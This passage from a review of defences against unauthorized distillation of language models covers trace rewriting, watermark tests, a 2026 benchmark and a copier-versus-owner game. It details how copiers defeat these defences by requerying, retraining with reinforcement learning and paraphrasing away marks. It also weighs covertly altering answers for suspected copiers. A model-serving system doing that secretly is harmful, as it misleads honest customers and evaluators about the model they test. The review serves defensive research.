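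One 7-billion-parameter original model gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on a set of science questions. Its surrogates scored 9 to 39 points below a baseline. The paper describes this baseline inconsistently, sometimes as a surrogate trained on unaltered answers and sometimes as one with no such training. The defence's strength is also hard to set. When Li and colleagues made it about three times stronger than their default, the scores of both the original and the surrogate fell to nearly zero.

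*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and uses a second model to rewrite each reasoning trace before the customer sees it. Its instructions are to keep the answer correct but make the text worse for training. To find good instructions, the researchers had a language model propose wordings, trained small proxy models on the resulting text, and told the language model which wordings harmed the proxies most.

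The best instructions cut surrogates' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The original's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. The rewriter was the stronger model, with about 120 billion parameters to the original's 7 billion. The owner of the strongest model shouldn't expect this gain, because there is nothing stronger to correct its mistakes. Allouah and colleagues also found that rewriting can considerably reduce the quality of the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to limit this damage by altering only a few influential parts of each trace, which also makes the changes harder to notice.

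### Copiers who clean the data or keep training

Most of these experiments assume that a copier sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, tested antidistillation sampling against copiers who make slightly more effort. Deleting repeated passages, which takes no extra queries, made the surrogate much more accurate. With twice as many queries as prompts, the copier could also ask again after a wrong answer. At the three weakest of five settings, this made the surrogate almost as accurate as one trained on unaltered text. Where the interface allowed pre-written openings, starting every reply with "First" added about five more points.

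Honest customers also have to repeat queries when they get a wrong answer. If each attempt succeeds independently, a customer needs an average of 1.15 queries per correct answer from a model that is right 87% of the time, and 1.43 from one that is right 70% of the time. Libon and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test should give the copier at least as many queries as an honest customer would need. With that allowance, copiers recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the stronger settings.

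A copier can also continue training the copy with reinforcement learning, as most developers now do. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), antidistillation sampling at first made a half-billion-parameter surrogate worse. After reinforcement learning, the difference almost disappeared at the settings that lowered the original's accuracy by 10% and 30%. It persisted only at a setting that lowered that accuracy by 86%, which would make the service useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

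Trace rewriting may be more robust. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing the rewritten traces made the surrogate even worse, as did a training method that emphasises the most informative steps. But they tested only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might undo the damage.

### Marks that a surrogate can inherit

The best-known watermark for generated text uses a secret key. Before each token is generated, a function of the key and the last few tokens selects a share γ of the vocabulary as the "green list", and the service slightly raises the logits of those tokens. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than would occur by chance. A surrogate trained on this text can learn a weaker form of the same preference for green tokens.

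To test a suspect model, the owner gives it n different beginnings of texts and measures g, the average probability that the next token is green. For a model that has learned nothing from the marked text, g should be close to γ. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, show that the probability of such a large excess by chance is at most

exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

If γ is 0.5 and g is 0.52, this limit is 0.45 for 1,000 beginnings, which is too high to be convincing, but 0.0003 for 10,000. A faint mark can therefore be good evidence if the owner can query the suspect often enough.

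The ordinary method raises the scores of all green tokens equally, including many that a surrogate would rarely learn to use. Xu and colleagues instead raise a green token's score in proportion to q(1 − L), where q is a proxy's probability for that token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets only 0.005. With the original model's accuracy on GSM8K held equal, this lowered the test's p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. That is still weak evidence for a public accusation, since about one in 100 innocent models could produce a p-value that low.

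Ma and colleagues used a different kind of mark. They inserted an arbitrary statement of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the traces. The owner later gives the suspect model the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. With 20 questions per test, they detected at least 99% of marked surrogates and wrongly flagged at most 2% of unmarked models. GINSEW, an older method that hides a wave pattern in the token probabilities, detected 4% to 8% and wrongly flagged 7% to 16%. The trigger survived paraphrasing, but customers received a statement unrelated to their question in a tenth of their traces.

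An owner who has not added any marks can still test a suspect model for signs that it was derived from theirs. DuFFin, for example, gives both models the same questions and measures how often they agree. Agreement is ambiguous evidence, because two models may have learned the same things from the same public sources.

Even a clear mark proves only that marked text reached the suspect's training data, perhaps from a public website.

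### The October 2026 benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested these methods separately, each with its own models and data. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks and ten defences under matched conditions. The main tests allowed 1,000 queries. In the comparison of attacks, the original model was Llama-3.3-70B and the surrogates started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

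| Attack | What the surrogate learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | the original's replies | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | only the answer, cut out of each reply | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | the replies and its own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | pairs that rank the original's reply above its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
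| GAD | a judge trained to tell its replies from the original's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | replies to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

Accuracy is the average over six tests, fidelity measures similarity to the original's replies, and repetition is the share of repeated four-word sequences. SODA was the most accurate by a small margin, QEDKS the most faithful, and Model Leeching the least repetitive. GAD had the lowest average accuracy but the highest score on GSM8K.

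Liu and colleagues tested altered answers against three of the attacks, using Qwen2.5-72B as the original model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the surrogate. The last three columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack | Accuracy with unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
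| QEDKS | 63.34% | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| SODA | 57.68% | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

Only one combination lowered the copier's score by more than about a point, and two raised it slightly. Trace rewriting never lowered the score by as much as one point, which is very different from the result of Ma and colleagues. The difference in set-up probably explains much of this gap. Ma and colleagues altered a reasoning model's worked solutions to maths problems, while 80% of the benchmark's query pool was general requests to a chatbot.

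The surrogates may also have learned too little for a defence to take away. Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 barely changed SeqKD's accuracy (60.70% to 60.54%) and lowered Model Leeching's from 61.68% to 56.30%.

The marks worked no better. Xu and colleagues' fingerprint left no usable evidence in any of the three surrogates, and GINSEW's signal was practically zero with or without the mark. Radioactivity, a test for inherited green-list marks, gave overwhelming evidence (p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸) in the QEDKS surrogate. But it gave almost the same figure, 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, for a QEDKS surrogate trained on unmarked answers, so an owner who relied on it could have confidently accused an innocent developer.

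DuFFin compared three surrogates with four control models on 508 questions. The surrogate agreed with the original more often than the control did in only 2 of the 12 pairs. This was a hard test, because three of the controls were Qwen models and probably shared training data with the original. But an owner would face the same difficulty in court, where the accused company could attribute the agreement to common sources.

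Liu and colleagues tested the three query detectors on batches of 50 queries. The June 2026 detector, which two of the same researchers had helped to develop, and SEAT both flagged every QEDKS batch. SeqKD drew its queries from the same kind of pool as the honest traffic, and the June detector flagged none of its batches, while SEAT flagged 5%. PRADA flagged 5% of SeqKD batches, no QEDKS batches and one of the four honest batches. Four honest batches are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. The test batches were also much smaller than the 1,500-query windows the June detector was designed for.

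Finally, Liu and colleagues rewrote marked answers before training, as a copier might do to remove a mark. Translating the answers into French and back cut the SeqKD surrogate's accuracy from a clean baseline of 58.29% to between 48.6% and 51.1%, depending on the mark. Paraphrasing cut it only to between 56.1% and 56.7%, but both methods made the surrogate much less faithful. A copier would have gained nothing from the rewriting, because the marks were already undetectable or too weak to count as evidence.

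The benchmark uses open models and small query budgets. Even 10,000 queries is far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the alleged campaigns against Claude, and a mark too faint to detect after 1,000 replies might be detectable after a million. The results give good reason to doubt claims that a defence works everywhere, but they don't show how well these defences would work at a large commercial service.

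### Whether a useful answer always teaches

The defences may share the problem that an answer good enough for a customer is also good enough to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where leaving out steps would hinder an honest researcher as much as someone copying the model.

Allouah and colleagues turn this conflict into a game. Let π(y | x) be the original's normal probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and v(x, y) the value of that reply as training data. The owner releases a different distribution, π′, that reduces the average value without straying too far from π. The copier then decides which of the released replies to emphasise, within a limit of its own. If v is fixed, each side's best response has a simple form:

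owner: π′(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) e^(−λv(x, y))

copier: weight(y | x) ∝ π′(y | x) e^(ηv(x, y)).

Substituting the first formula into the second gives π(y | x) e^((η−λ)v(x, y)). If η equals λ, the two changes cancel and the copier recovers the original distribution. Suppose the original model gives a helpful reply 80% of the time and a useless one 20%, and the owner alters this to 50% each. A copier who counts each helpful reply four times restores the ratio of 80 to 20. To do this, the copier must be able to recognise the helpful replies and have enough of them to train on.

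Allouah and colleagues tested such a copier on GSM8K. They also introduced Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less computation and mixes the original model's token probabilities with those of a weaker proxy model.

| Text released | Original's accuracy | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, chosen weights | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
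| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

When a copier chose its weights, antidistillation sampling lowered the scores of the original and the surrogate by about five points each and nearly tripled the time to generate a reply.

The game describes each side's best response and does not prove that protection is impossible. It also measures usefulness by how close the altered replies stay to the normal ones, but many customers need only part of a reply. In the earlier greatest common divisor example, the service could leave out the division steps, which teach the method, without harming a customer who needs only the number.

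Even so, a bare answer has some training value, because a copier can reward the surrogate for reaching it. A summary is more useful. In an experiment with open models, Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand summaries into full traces. After reinforcement learning, a surrogate trained on the expanded traces improved about as much as one trained on the real traces. The argument that useful answers can train a surrogate is therefore strongest for proofs, lessons and computer code, where the customer is paying for the steps, and weaker for a service that only approves or rejects a payment.

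### Altering answers only for suspected copiers

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that copiers gain less from them. Other customers would still get normal answers, so the owner could alter the suspects' answers more heavily than would be acceptable for everyone. A copier who doesn't notice the change may train on slightly worse answers for weeks, whereas if its account were closed, it would know immediately that it needed another. But the agencies also report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures.

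Companies may already be using related methods. Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic's service added invented tool definitions to some sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code. They cite a blogger's analysis of leaked source code.

Secrecy also makes mistakes more harmful. The filter in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 10,000 honest requests a day. If the owner altered the answers to these requests and accuracy fell by five percentage points, as it did with antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, customers would receive about 500 more wrong answers a day. They would get no warning, as with Kariyappa and Qureshi's deliberately wrong answers, and they might pass faulty code on to people who have never used the service.

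Evaluators are at particular risk because their tests can look like extraction. If the owner alters the answers they receive, they will measure the altered model and publish the results as if they applied to the one everybody else uses. A safety tester might report a fault that ordinary users never encounter, or miss one that affects them. Gao and colleagues' test for substituted models might alert evaluators to the change.

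Marking the answers sent to a suspected customer would do less harm than making them worse, since a wrongly suspected customer would still get usable answers. But the mark is useful only if it survives training, and in the benchmark it usually didn't. An owner confident enough to give a customer false answers should normally have enough evidence to close the account openly, which at least gives the customer a chance to object.
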